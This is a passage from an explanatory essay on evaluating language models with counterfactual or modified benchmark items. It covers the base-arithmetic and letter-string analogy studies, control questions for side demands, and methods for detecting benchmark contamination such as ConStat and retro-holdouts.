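The addition scores come from prompts with an instruction to think step by step. Without that instruction, GPT-4 fell from 100% to 23.4%. Claude and PaLM-2 scored about 50% on the check, so they may have ignored the base, and their failures at addition are weak evidence of whether they could add by a new rule.

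GPT-4's result is more informative. The model made 20 errors in the 200 checks. Suppose all 20 were on numbers that need a carry, so that it carried correctly 80% of the time. Suppose also that every addition needed two carries. Misunderstanding the base would then lower its accuracy from 98% to about 63% (0.98 × 0.8 × 0.8). The observed 39% is far below that, so misunderstanding the base can't explain the whole drop.

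The two sets of sums also differ slightly in how often they involve a carry. Wu and colleagues kept only base-9 sums whose answers would be different in base 10, and all of these involve a carry, while about a quarter of random two-digit sums in base 10 do not. This hardly matters for GPT-4, which got nearly all the base-10 sums right.

A more serious limitation is that finding the next number only requires adding 1, while addition in general also requires facts such as 7 + 6 = 14 in base 9. Someone who learned arithmetic in base 10 knows by heart that 7 + 6 = 13 but has to work out the base-9 version. The check therefore shows that GPT-4 understood the rule, but not that it could reliably carry out every operation the rule requires.

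With 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy at base-9 addition rose to 88.4%, against 99.9% in base 10, so the gap shrank from about 60 points to 11.5. Wu and colleagues stress that a gap remained and that further examples were adding little. Still, GPT-4 could usually add in base 9 once it had seen worked examples.

### Results on the other tasks

The table shows GPT-4's results on six of the other tasks, again with step-by-step prompts. For tasks with several changed rules, the table shows only one.

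| Task | Changed rule | Usual rule (%) | Changed rule (%) | Check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting what Python code returns | Lists start at position 1, not 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
| Giving coordinates of objects in a room | East and west swap | 98.0 | 23.0 | 100 |
| Naming a note in a famous melody | A key other than C major | 64.3 | 44.9 | 94.3 |
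| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting squares | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | Two of three cards must share a number | 100 | 61.0 | 96.0 |

The room task is the most convincing of these. Swapping east and west adds no steps, and GPT-4 wrote down the new directions correctly in the same answer in which it misplaced the objects. With all the directions rotated by 180 degrees, it placed only 9% of rooms correctly, less than the 17% expected from guessing, probably because it often went back to the usual directions. The chess result is harder to interpret because the check covered only where the pieces start, and judging an opening also requires following them through four moves from unfamiliar squares.

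Wu and colleagues question whether the versions are equally hard. Base 11 has an extra digit to reason about, and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. A musician asked for a note in an unusual key may first recall it in the usual key and then transpose it, which adds a step. If GPT-4 did this, and its 94.3% on the check (naming notes of the new scale) measures the second step, its 64.3% accuracy in C major would fall to about 61% (0.643 × 0.943). That would explain about four of the 19 points lost. The estimate is rough because the C major score comes from only 56 questions and transposing also involves working out the note's place in the original scale.

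Number bases provide better evidence against a simple difficulty explanation. Base 16 has six digits that base 10 lacks and base 11 has one, so base 16 should be harder, but GPT-4 scored 74.0% in base 16 and 56.5% in base 11. The likely reason is that GPT-4 had more practice with base 16, which is much more common in computing. This comparison can't separate practice with base 16 from recall of particular sums.

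Scores under the usual and changed rules also tended to rise and fall together. Longer sums were harder in every base, chords that GPT-4 often got wrong on a normal guitar were also difficult on a retuned one, and models that did better under the usual rules mostly did better under the changed ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that part of the skill transfers, and that a model can both reason and recite on the same task. The room task was an exception, as PaLM-2 scored lower than GPT-4 under the usual directions (84%) but reached 91% when they were rotated by 180 degrees.

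All four models date from early 2023, and no one seems to have published a re-run of all 11 tasks on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest newer result comes from *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), which tested two small models trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards right answers. On problems with premises that contradict known facts, one model's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% and the other's from 64.2% to 36.0%. The paper attributes these drops to reciting, based partly on the models' written reasoning. The drops support that explanation only if the models understood the changed premises and could carry out the steps that followed.

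### The dispute over letter-string analogies

A longer argument about side demands began with *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022), which reported that GPT-3 could reason by analogy without training on the task. One of its tests used puzzles such as "if *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, what does *i j k l* change to?" Most people replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet and answer *i j k m*. Other puzzles involve changes such as removing a repeated letter or sorting letters into order. GPT-3's odds of a right answer were 1.76 times those of the 57 students tested.

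**Shuffled alphabets.** Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3 might have trained on similar puzzles. They told it to use a fictional alphabet, beginning *x y l k w b f z t*, and widened the step from one letter to two. GPT-3's accuracy fell below 10% on four of the six puzzle types, while the accuracy of 121 students stayed about the same. The original study's first author had expected people to find the new puzzles much harder too, and the students' results answer that objection.

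Hodel and West's comprehension check was weaker. When they shuffled the alphabet but kept the one-letter step, GPT-3 retained at least 30% of its original accuracy on all but one type of puzzle, and they took this as evidence that it could process the new alphabet. But a model could lose most of its accuracy to the shuffling and still pass this check. GPT-3's results on removing repeated letters and sorting are more informative, because it did about as well on them as before. Those puzzles already contain the letters of the answer, so GPT-3's errors on the others may have come from difficulty finding a new letter in the unfamiliar order.

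Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, tested more directly whether models could find neighbouring letters in an altered alphabet. They moved between 2 and 20 letters, or replaced the alphabet with a list of symbols, and asked which letter or symbol came just before or after a given one. GPT-4 was right at least 93% of the time in every alphabet. GPT-3.5 was less reliable. When two letters were moved, it named the previous letter correctly in only 49% of the cases that involved a moved letter. On the analogy puzzles, people averaged 75% and GPT-4 45%. GPT-4's failures therefore did not come from an inability to find a neighbouring letter when asked.

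In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the puzzles require a solver to find each letter's position in the shuffled alphabet by counting along a list, which language models did badly. They gave puzzles with Hodel and West's alphabet to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. In one, *q a h v* changes to *q a h m*, and the question is what *k w b f* changes to. GPT-4 wrote a program that looked up the letters' positions, which were 12, 13, 14, 15 for the first string and 12, 13, 14, 17 for the second. It concluded that the last letter moves two places and correctly answered *k w b t*.

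With code, GPT-4 did about as well as people. It solved 70 of 120 puzzles, but its success depended heavily on the type:

| Type of puzzle | Solved with code, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Replace the last letter with a later one | 19 |
| Remove a repeated letter | 18 |
| Replace the first letter with an earlier one | 16 |
| Extend the sequence | 11 |
| Sort the letters | 6 |
| Repair a sequence with one wrong letter | 0 |

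The counting explanation fits the first four rows well. Nine of the failures at extending a sequence came from puzzles with a two-letter step, and in those GPT-4 had not used code to measure the step. Counting doesn't explain the last two rows, but the answer key may partly explain them. In one sorting puzzle, *x k l y w* changes to *x y l k w*. The intended rule is to put the letters in order, but swapping the second and fourth letters fits just as well. Of the 34 wrong answers in these two rows, 22 followed an alternative rule that fitted the example.

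In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) later rejected the counting explanation. They argued that a solver needs to know only what "next" and "previous" mean in the new alphabet, not that *b* is the sixth letter. In their new summary of the checks, GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time and the previous one 97% of the time when the pair involved a moved letter. They also repeated the human comparison with 263 participants. On the simplest puzzles, people again did better than GPT-4, scoring 75% to its 45%. The gap was much smaller on puzzles that also changed the form of the string, for instance by reversing it. With one such change, people scored 36% and GPT-4 scored 27%.

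They then found a similar drop in a task with no alphabet. The solver sees a three-by-three grid of digits with one cell missing and has to fill it in to fit the pattern. Webb and colleagues had always left out the bottom-right cell. When Lewis and Mitchell left out a random one, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose slightly, from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 correctly identified the missing cell nine times out of nine. Letter counting can't explain this result, but a different side demand might, because the model can fill in a missing last cell by continuing the text, while any other cell requires it to use digits that come after the gap.

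In the published version of their reply, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) added controls to isolate the effect of running code. Ordinary GPT-4 solved 21.7% of the shuffled puzzles. The version with code solved 22.5% when they told it not to run any, so its advantage came from running code rather than from another difference between the versions. Step-by-step reasoning without code helped a little, but left GPT-4 well below people. They also asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet, up to two places in either direction, and it was right only 10.8% of the time.

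This result is consistent with Lewis and Mitchell's near-perfect scores because the two controls test different operations. A solver must first work out how the letters in the example are related and then apply the same relation to a new letter. Measuring a distance tests the first operation, and naming the next letter tests the second. GPT-4 could name the next letter but couldn't measure the distance, so passing the comprehension check didn't rule out a side demand.

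Whether measuring the distance is a side demand depends on what the study claims to test. Webb and colleagues regard it as preparing the inputs for analogical reasoning. For Lewis and Mitchell, the puzzles test whether a solver understands succession in a new order, and a program that converts letters into numbers replaces the new order with a familiar one. Webb and colleagues answer that people also solve unfamiliar problems by recasting them as familiar ones, and that GPT-4 wrote the code without being told to. This is a good argument that GPT-4 with code can solve such analogies, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 without code has the same ability and lacks only a way to count.

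Another study suggests that the explanation differs between models. In *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) gave simple letter strings to adults, children aged seven to nine and several models, using the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and a list of symbols.

| Accuracy (%) | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
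| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |

In a control task, the models had to give the letters one or two places before and after a given letter. Llama did well in Latin and Greek but poorly with symbols, just as on the analogies, so trouble finding the letters may explain its drop. This doesn't explain Claude's drop, since Claude did about equally well on the control in all three alphabets, or GPT-4o's drop in Greek, since GPT-4o did well on the control in both Latin and Greek. The models could write only ten tokens (short pieces of text) per answer, which left no room for reasoning.

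Current models have much less trouble with counting. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters correctly 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% with extensive reasoning. The test had only five items, and counting letters is not quite the same as finding positions in a shuffled alphabet. Still, an explanation that was plausible for GPT-4 in 2024 may not hold for a 2026 model, so each new study needs to run its own controls.

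### Writing controls and supplying aids

Researchers can begin by listing everything a solver has to do in each version, from reading the text to formatting the answer. The demands that matter most are those the modification makes harder to meet. In Pellegrino and Mauro's study, the language models had to write MiniZinc for every version, so its syntax is unlikely to explain much of the drop. Failure to notice that order matters is a more plausible explanation, because replacing the cars with knapsacks may have made this harder to notice.

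Each suspected demand then needs a control question, asked in a separate conversation so that it doesn't act as a hint. For the knapsacks, the control could ask whether two production runs with the same knapsacks in a different order count as different solutions. The control should involve the demand in the same way as the item does, unlike a check that only ever adds 1. The researchers should also work out in advance what a model would score if it ignored the change.

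Researchers can also control for side demands by scoring parts of an answer separately. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports that when only the first letter of a string should change, a small Gemma model got that letter right 23.6% of the time and the unchanged last letter 100% of the time. The model evidently had trouble with making the change rather than with copying letters or formatting the answer.

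If a control reveals a problem, the researchers can supply an aid that takes over the side demand, such as a calculator. Both versions need the aid, as in this invented example:

| | Original items | Modified items | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without calculator | 92% | 70% | 22 points |
| With calculator | 94% | 88% | 6 points |

The calculator removes 16 points of the 22-point drop, so arithmetic caused most of it. If the researchers had provided a calculator only for the modified items, they would have compared 92% with 88% and reported a drop of four points instead of six. Webb and colleagues compared GPT-4's score using code on the shuffled alphabet with people's scores, not with its own score using code on the ordinary alphabet, so their result doesn't show how much of the drop the code removed. An aid that brings scores on both versions close to 100% is also uninformative, because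 the drop would shrink regardless of its cause.

An aid meant to remove a side demand can also do the task being tested. A base-9 calculator would solve Wu and colleagues' addition problems for the model. A table of single-digit sums in base 9 would supply only the equivalents of facts the model already knows in base 10, and the model would still have to carry. If providing such tables for both bases eliminated the drop in accuracy from base 10 to base 9, the model's method of adding would have transferred to base 9 even though its knowledge of single-digit sums had not. For letter-string problems, numbering the letters of the alphabet in the prompt would remove the need to count but leave the model to find the relation. Telling the model that the last letter moves two places would reveal the relation.

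Researchers can check for an excessive aid by trying it on items that lack the side demand. A calculator, for example, should barely change accuracy on problems with very small numbers. If it raises accuracy there too, it is probably helping with something else, perhaps by prompting the model to set out its steps. Researchers can also ask whether someone without the capability could succeed by using the aid mechanically. In constraint programming, a MiniZinc reference sheet is acceptable by this standard because it helps with syntax and leaves the modelling to the language model. A list of the unknowns and rules is excessive because extracting them from the description is a large part of what the study is meant to measure.

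## Finding out whether memorisation explains the drop

If a model does worse on modified items that are valid, as hard as the originals and free of extra side demands, memorisation is the obvious remaining explanation. Inferring it by elimination is risky, though, because no study can exclude every alternative. It is better to have positive evidence that the model trained on the benchmark and that this raised its score.

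### Why the drop is a poor guide to exposure

If developers published their training data, researchers could look up which items a model had seen and check whether its accuracy fell more on modified versions of those items than on modified versions of the others. They can't do this for the leading models, and the drop alone can lead them to overestimate or underestimate the effect of memorisation.

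Scores can differ between two sets of similar items without any contamination. *AusClinBench* (2026), a benchmark on Australian clinical policy, has 30 public questions and 112 that its creators keep private. On average, 28 models scored 3.8 percentage points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, and only seven scored higher. Exposure to the public questions would have raised scores on them, so those questions are probably harder. If the private questions had been the harder ones, a gap of the same size would have looked like contamination.

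A contaminated model's score can also hold steady on modified questions. In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) deliberately trained small models on benchmark questions and then tested them on rephrased versions. Among the models trained on GSM8K, this test failed to detect contamination in exactly those that had trained on reworded questions or had gone through the training set only once. The paper notes that these kinds of exposure are also more likely in practice.

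### Looking for traces of the benchmark

One way to check whether a model has seen a text before is to give it the first half and see whether it can write the rest. Pellegrino and Mauro did this with their problem descriptions and compared the continuations with the originals by hand. They counted a continuation as similar if it shared the original's objective, phrasing structure and central idea. By this standard, Claude 4 completed five of the 11 descriptions, GPT-4 four and DeepSeek-R1 six. They suspect that at least one of R1's six matches was due to chance, because the continuation was generic.

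Two of their examples show how much the similarity ratings depend on the judge. For Social Golfers, Claude's continuation required every pair to play together exactly once instead of at most once, and the researchers judged it very similar to the original. But it omits the goal of maximising the number of weeks, and it has no solution for 32 golfers, since each would have to meet 31 others, three at a time. For the Perfect Square problem, GPT-4's continuation omitted the requirement that all the squares have different sizes, so the researchers judged it dissimilar, but it began with the same five words as the original, "For a perfect placement problem". Unless the prompt already contained those words, they are better evidence of recall than Claude's loose paraphrase of a famous puzzle.

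A model may also produce a close match because the first half makes the ending predictable, or because it knows the problem from textbooks, without having seen this description or its MiniZinc solution. Failing to match is only weak evidence against memorisation, since a model could remember how to model a problem but not how CSPLib words it. A useful control would be to have models also complete newly written descriptions in the same style, with judges rating all the continuations without knowing which descriptions are new.

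The completions are more informative if we compare them with the results for each problem. If lost recall caused the drop, the models should have lost more on the descriptions they could complete. The table covers all 33 combinations of language model and problem:

| | Combinations | Correct, original | Correct, new context | Correct, new context and distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description completed | 15 | 13 | 9 | 1 |
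| Description not completed | 18 | 17 | 13 | 9 |

With only a new context, each group lost four correct answers, so the drops were similar, at 27 points for the completed descriptions and 22 for the others. With the distractor as well, the drops were 80 and 44 points. Memorisation could explain this larger gap, but the explicit formulas in some problems explain it at least as well. Eight of the nine correct answers in the bottom right cell came from three problems with an explicit formula, and only one language model had completed the description of any of these.

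In a second test, the model has to restore a hidden word. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) applied this test to benchmarks in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Qwen3.8-27B restored 43–70% of the hidden words, but mostly because the same word appeared in the other sentence. When the hidden words occurred nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to 23–35% and no benchmark stood out. Some of the remaining successes must be ordinary guesses, since only a few words fit a typical gap.

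Hiding part of a wrong option in a multiple-choice question makes it harder for a model to restore the missing text by guessing. *Benchmark Inflation* (Haimes, Wenner and colleagues, 2024) compared published results from such a test with its own estimates of how much exposure to the benchmark had inflated three models' scores. Mistral 7B restored the most options (15%) but had the least inflation (8.5 points), while GPT-3.5 restored the fewest (10%) and had the most inflation (13.1 points). Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result gives no reason to use the restoration rate as a measure of inflation.

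A third test uses the probabilities a model assigns to each token of a text, which tend to be higher for text it trained on. In the GSM1k study, models that gave GSM8K higher probabilities tended to have larger drops. But a model can also assign high probabilities because it trained on the sources a benchmark draws from. Of the benchmarks that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested, the first two rounds of ANLI looked the most like text that OLMo 3, a model with public training data, had trained on. They searched the data of its predecessor, OLMo 2, and found text from over 70% of the premises in those rounds but from at most 4% of the longer hypotheses. ANLI takes these premises from Wikipedia, so the matches evidently came from training on Wikipedia rather than on ANLI itself.

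Further training can also make it harder to detect that a model was trained on benchmark items. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a model trained on such items and then with reinforcement learning. Three detection methods had average scores between 47% and 57%, where guessing would score 50%.

Researchers can also compare items published before and after a model's training cutoff, the date of the latest text in its training data. In *AssayBench*, De Brouwer, Edwards and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict which genes would matter most in laboratory experiments called screens. On 19 screens published after September 2025, language models lost more accuracy than a small predictor trained only on the benchmark's older screens. But 17 of the 19 came from one category that made up about 12% of the main test set. Across the whole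 benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro did worse on newer screens largely because they had fewer citations. The researchers consider this consistent with memorisation, because more texts discuss highly cited screens. Highly cited screens may also involve better-understood genes, which would make the screens easier to predict.

Comparisons by date soon stop working for commercial models. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (2026) gives the example of a test set with material up to March 2024. By the time of the study, the oldest Gemini model still available had a cutoff of June 2024, so it had probably seen everything in the set. A recent date also doesn't guarantee that a problem is new to the model, because its author may have adapted an old one.

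### When a model repeats the original answer

Researchers can look for signs that a model has memorised the answers instead of the text. *LastingBench* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used questions about long documents. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each question to contradict the original, left the document unchanged and let models answer "I don't know". On the benchmark HotpotQA, Claude 3 Haiku still gave the original answer to 40% of the contradictory questions, and Fang and colleagues concluded that models rely heavily on memorised answers.

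The document still contains the original answer, so a model that reads the question carelessly, or takes the contradiction for a slip, can find that answer without remembering anything. Repeating the original answer is stronger evidence of memorisation in a word problem with new numbers, because the old answer usually appears nowhere in the text. Even then, researchers should check how often an uncontaminated model gives the same wrong answer, since a common misreading might also produce it.

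Fang and colleagues treat two other results as signs of memorisation: correct answers when the model sees no document, and lower accuracy when the question is reworded but keeps its meaning. The table shows all three results for HotpotQA.

| | Correct without the document (%) | Original answer to a contradictory question (%) | Change after rephrasing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 37 | 40 | +3 |
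| Qwen2.5-32B | 27 | 37 | −3 |
| Phi-4 | 27 | 34 | +5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 29 | −7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 26 | 21 | −12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 28 | 19 | −7 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 18 | −12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39 | 13 | −9 |

The second and third signs conflict, so they can't both be good measures of memorisation. The four models that repeated the original answer most often lost an average of half a point after rephrasing, while the other four lost 10 points. A model that is insensitive to the exact wording of a question would produce this pattern, because it would miss a contradiction and a paraphrase would have little effect on its answers.

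A model that answers correctly without the evidence passage may be using general knowledge rather than memorised answers. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the evidence passages from a set of biomedical questions, and the models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance. The study found no sign that the models had memorised the benchmark, and general knowledge of biology most likely explains the scores.

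Differences in ability can also distort comparisons between models. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026), a study of tax-law questions, reports an indirect contamination score of about 90% for Gemini 3 Pro and 30% for GPT-4.1. Gemini also answered more of the questions correctly (95% against 86%). The paper links the higher accuracy to contamination, but Gemini 3 Pro is newer and generally stronger, and greater ability could have raised both its contamination score and its accuracy.

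### Comparing with a reference model

None of these tests measures how much of a drop comes from recall, but a comparison with a reference model can. Suppose a target model falls from 88% to 80% on the modified items and an uncontaminated reference model falls from 60% to 55%:

| | Original | Modified | Drop in points | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 88% | 80% | 8 | 0.606 |
| Reference | 60% | 55% | 5 | 0.205 |
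| **Excess drop of the target** | | | **3** | **0.401** |

The log-odds of an accuracy *p* are ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), which puts accuracies on the scale that item response theory uses for ability and difficulty. Whether performance is measured in accuracy or log-odds, the excess drop measures lost recall only if, without memorisation, rewriting the problems would have lowered both models' performance by the same amount. Economists make the same assumption, called parallel trends, when they compare a region that changed a policy with one that did not.

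The choice of scale matters because the two models' accuracies on the original problems are so far apart. If rewriting the problems lowers every model's accuracy by five points, recall explains three points of the target's eight-point drop. If it instead lowers every model's log-odds of a correct answer by 0.205, rewriting alone would take the target from 88% to 85.7%, and recall explains the other 5.7 points. The second assumption is usually more plausible, as item response theory implies. The choice would hardly matter if the reference model's accuracy were close to 88%.

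The assumption can fail on both scales. If the reference model has also memorised some of the benchmark, its drop includes lost recall, so the excess underestimates the effect of memorisation. The same happens if the reference model is weak and side demands lower its score more than the target's. The excess is an overestimate if the target has a weakness unrelated to the benchmark, such as trouble with the style of the rewrites. Researchers can check for such a weakness by rewriting some problems that neither model has seen. The excess on those problems should be close to zero.

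*VeRA* (2026) recommends control benchmarks for a similar reason. Its method turns problems into small programs, which then generate fresh versions. Of 16 models tested on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, MiniMax M2 lost 29 points on the 2024 set, twice the average drop of about 14. It also had the largest drop on the 2025 set. On the much easier GSM8K, fresh versions lowered the score of only one of the 16 models, so the generated text itself does not seem to lower scores. MiniMax M2's unusually large drop makes it reasonable to suspect memorisation. But if all the models had trained on AIME problems, the average drop also includes lost recall, and the difference between MiniMax M2's drop and the average understates how much it had memorised.

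### ConStat and retro-holdouts

Dekoninck and colleagues developed ConStat to avoid assuming that a rewrite lowers every model's score by the same amount. They ran 20 reference models on both the original benchmark and a comparison set, added an imaginary model that guesses at random, and fitted a curve that predicts a model's original score from its comparison score. The estimated inflation is the model's actual score on the original benchmark minus the predicted score. In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the comparison set, from which the curve predicts 37% on the original. It actually scores 72%, so the estimated inflation is 35 points. The method still assumes that uncontaminated models with equal scores on the comparison set would have equal scores on the original.

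The comparison set can consist of rephrased items, new items of the same kind or a different benchmark for the same skill. To test the method, the researchers trained 61 models on half of a benchmark, in its original or rephrased form, and took the gap between scores on the two halves as the true inflation. Comparison with new items identified 98% of these models, while comparison with rephrased items identified 89% of the 46 trained on the original wording. Among the models identified by rephrasing on GSM8K, the inflation estimated from new items was about 2.3 times the estimate from rephrased items. A study that only rephrases its items may therefore detect less than half of the inflation.

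The results for public models fit this pattern. ConStat found no inflation in any of the 20 reference models when it used rephrased items and compared each model with the other 19. With new items, it found four cases of inflation, including about 8 points for Mistral 7B on GSM8K and nearly 7 for Llama 3 70B on ARC.

Comparing against a different benchmark gives larger estimates that are harder to trust. Phi-2's score on GSM8K appeared to be inflated by 36 points relative to MathQA, another maths test. The researchers suspect the format caused this, because Phi-2 could write out its reasoning on GSM8K but had to pick an option immediately on MathQA. This breaks the assumption behind the curve, since a model trained to reason in steps will do better on GSM8K than others with the same MathQA score.

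Dekoninck and colleagues define contamination as inflated performance that does not generalise, whatever the cause. This definition suits someone choosing a model who wants to know if a score is reliable. It is less useful for explaining the score, because a developer could inflate it without training on any benchmark items, for instance by testing many versions of a model on the benchmark and releasing the best one.

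*MathConstruct* (2025), a benchmark of olympiad problems, used ConStat to compare models on its original items and on versions rephrased by GPT-4o. Only o1-mini showed a notable difference, of 4.0 ± 3.6 points, which was no longer significant after a correction for testing 12 models. This is limited reassurance, because Dekoninck and colleagues' experiments showed that rephrasing is a weak test. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) reanalysed the individual answers released with ConStat and found what its title states. If that holds more widely, contamination is a bigger problem for claims about what a model can do than for deciding which model is better.

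Haimes and colleagues took more trouble over the new items. They wrote what they call a **retro-holdout**, a substitute for the private test set that a benchmark never had. Their target was the part of TruthfulQA that asks about common misconceptions, and they did not use language models to write the questions. The new set then had to pass four tests of similarity:

- People who saw two original questions and a new one picked out the new one 31% of the time, when guessing would give 33%.
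- A small language model trained to tell the two sets apart was right 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.
- A numerical measure of similarity in meaning found no significant difference between the sets.
- Three models that predate TruthfulQA did about equally well on both sets.

Haimes and colleagues then tested 20 newer models and found scores inflated by up to 16 points. The older models, like GPT-2 for GSM1k, serve as references because they cannot have trained on the benchmark. But the sets pass each test if the researchers fail to find a difference, which is more likely when the data are imprecise. For two of the three older models, the margins of error on the difference in difficulty were more than seven points either way. The third had a margin of 2.8 points. Difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain a gap of 16 points, at least if the new questions are no harder for strong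 models than for weak ones, but it could more easily explain a smaller gap.

The researchers conclude that any significant gap must come from some form of "evaluation gaming", meaning anything in a model's development that raises its benchmark score above its practical usefulness. This includes more than memorisation, since a developer who used TruthfulQA to decide which misconceptions to correct would produce the same gap. The new set will also become less useful as newer models appear, because parts of it appeared online in January 2024 and the researchers vouch for it only with models trained on earlier data.

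It is easier to hold items back from the start, as *AusClinBench* did. *AusClinBench* warns that its comparison of public and private questions is not a test of contamination, but the comparison could become a useful baseline. If models normally score about four points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, a future model that scores two points higher on the public questions is doing about six points better on them than the usual gap would predict.

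### Experiments with known exposure

The surest way to know what a model has seen is to train it oneself. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, did this with puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The solver has to work out from people's statements who is which. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size, then changed one statement, or part of one, so that the solution was different. Their memorisation score is

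*(puzzles solved − puzzles solved both before and after the change) ÷ all puzzles*

If a model solves 90 of 100 training puzzles but only 40 of those 90 after the change, its score is (90 − 40) ÷ 100, or 0.5. The trained models reached about 0.5 on puzzles with eight people.

Some inconsistency is normal without memorisation. A model with an independent 50% chance of solving each puzzle would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no other probability gives a higher score. So if the changed puzzles are equally hard, unreliable reasoning alone can't explain a score of 0.5. The models were also generally less consistent on puzzles they had trained on than on new ones. Together, these are good evidence that the models had memorised many of the solutions.

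The models that memorised puzzles also learned to solve new ones. Accuracy on new puzzles rose as the memorisation score rose, even when the training data contained answers without reasoning. After training on the answers to 10,000 eight-person puzzles, GPT-4o mini solved 52% of new ones, up from almost none. Memorisation of a benchmark is therefore not evidence that a model cannot do the task.

In one modification, Xie and colleagues redefined knights as liars and knaves as truthful. Accuracy fell almost to zero, and Llama's memorisation score rose to about 0.8. They suggest that the models did not apply the new definitions because they associate knights with honesty. That association would also affect puzzles the models had never seen, so this result should not count as recall of the training puzzles.

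In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo 3 on differently worded equivalents of half the items in a benchmark, then tested it on the originals of both halves. The benchmarks included MuSR, which consists of reasoning problems told as stories, and MBPP, which consists of short programming tasks.

| Accuracy (%) | MuSR, seen half | MuSR, unseen half | MBPP, seen half | MBPP, unseen half |
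|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 66.0 | – | 46.4 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 63.0 | 48.8 |
| Equivalents | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 55.1 | 53.6 |

On MuSR, the model gained about 20 points on items it had never seen in any form. A researcher who compared its accuracy on seen items and fresh ones of the same kind would have found no drop and might have declared the model uncontaminated. This is a problem for every method that relies on new items, including GSM1k, ConStat and retro-holdouts.

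The model did get better at MuSR problems, so whether the gain is illegitimate depends on the claim being made. Spiesberger and colleagues call the improvement shallow because accuracy on a related test of detective stories stayed at around 28%. But guessing on that test gives about 24%, so a model this weak might have shown no gain there even if its reasoning had improved. On MBPP, training on equivalents also raised accuracy on another programming benchmark from 55% to 67%, which looks like ordinary learning. On a third benchmark, of logic puzzles, training on equivalents barely helped or even did harm.

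Such equivalents are common. The researchers searched 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all the data from its later training stages. They found at least one equivalent for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these equivalents.

To imitate realistic exposure, the researchers trained three models on 10,000 examples that included four equivalents of each seen MuSR item. By the end of training, accuracy on unseen items was 10 to 11 points higher than in models trained without the equivalents. This exposure is realistic for a single item but less so for the benchmark, because 5% of the examples were MuSR problems, and the researchers had found no MuSR equivalents in the Olmo 3 data they searched. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the model trained without equivalents got worse.

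Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also used public training data, but without changing the models. They compared items whose premises appear in OLMo's training data with items whose premises do not. They altered both kinds of item in five ways, such as removing all the nouns or shuffling the words, and measured how much accuracy four open models lost on four test sets, which gave 80 comparisons. If recall helped a model answer altered items, it should have lost less accuracy on those with premises in the training data. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in only seven comparisons, when about four would be expected by chance, and those seven differences were not all in the same direction. The average difference was less than one point.

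They also tested eight models on 368 new items based on text from September 2026 or later. Some items imitated MNLI, an older benchmark whose hypotheses often contain clues to the answer, such as the word "not", which makes a hypothesis more likely to contradict the premise. Others avoided such clues. When the researchers removed the nouns, the models kept 50–75% of their performance above chance on the MNLI-style items and 37–57% on the items without clues. When they kept only nouns and verbs, which removes words such as "not", all seven models they tested kept more of their performance on the items without clues. Since the models had never seen any of these items, clues in the wording explain the pattern much better than memorisation.

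Memorisation may still contribute when accuracy drops on a modified benchmark. Removing the nouns from a sentence removes information, often so much that people cannot answer the item. A high score on such items is therefore suspicious, but a capable model should score highly on a rewrite that preserves the meaning. The measure of exposure was also crude. It recorded whether a premise appeared word for word in the data, not whether the model had seen the whole item with its answer, and it relied on OLMo's data even for models from other developers. Reworded copies, which Spiesberger and colleagues found to be common, would have counted as unseen.

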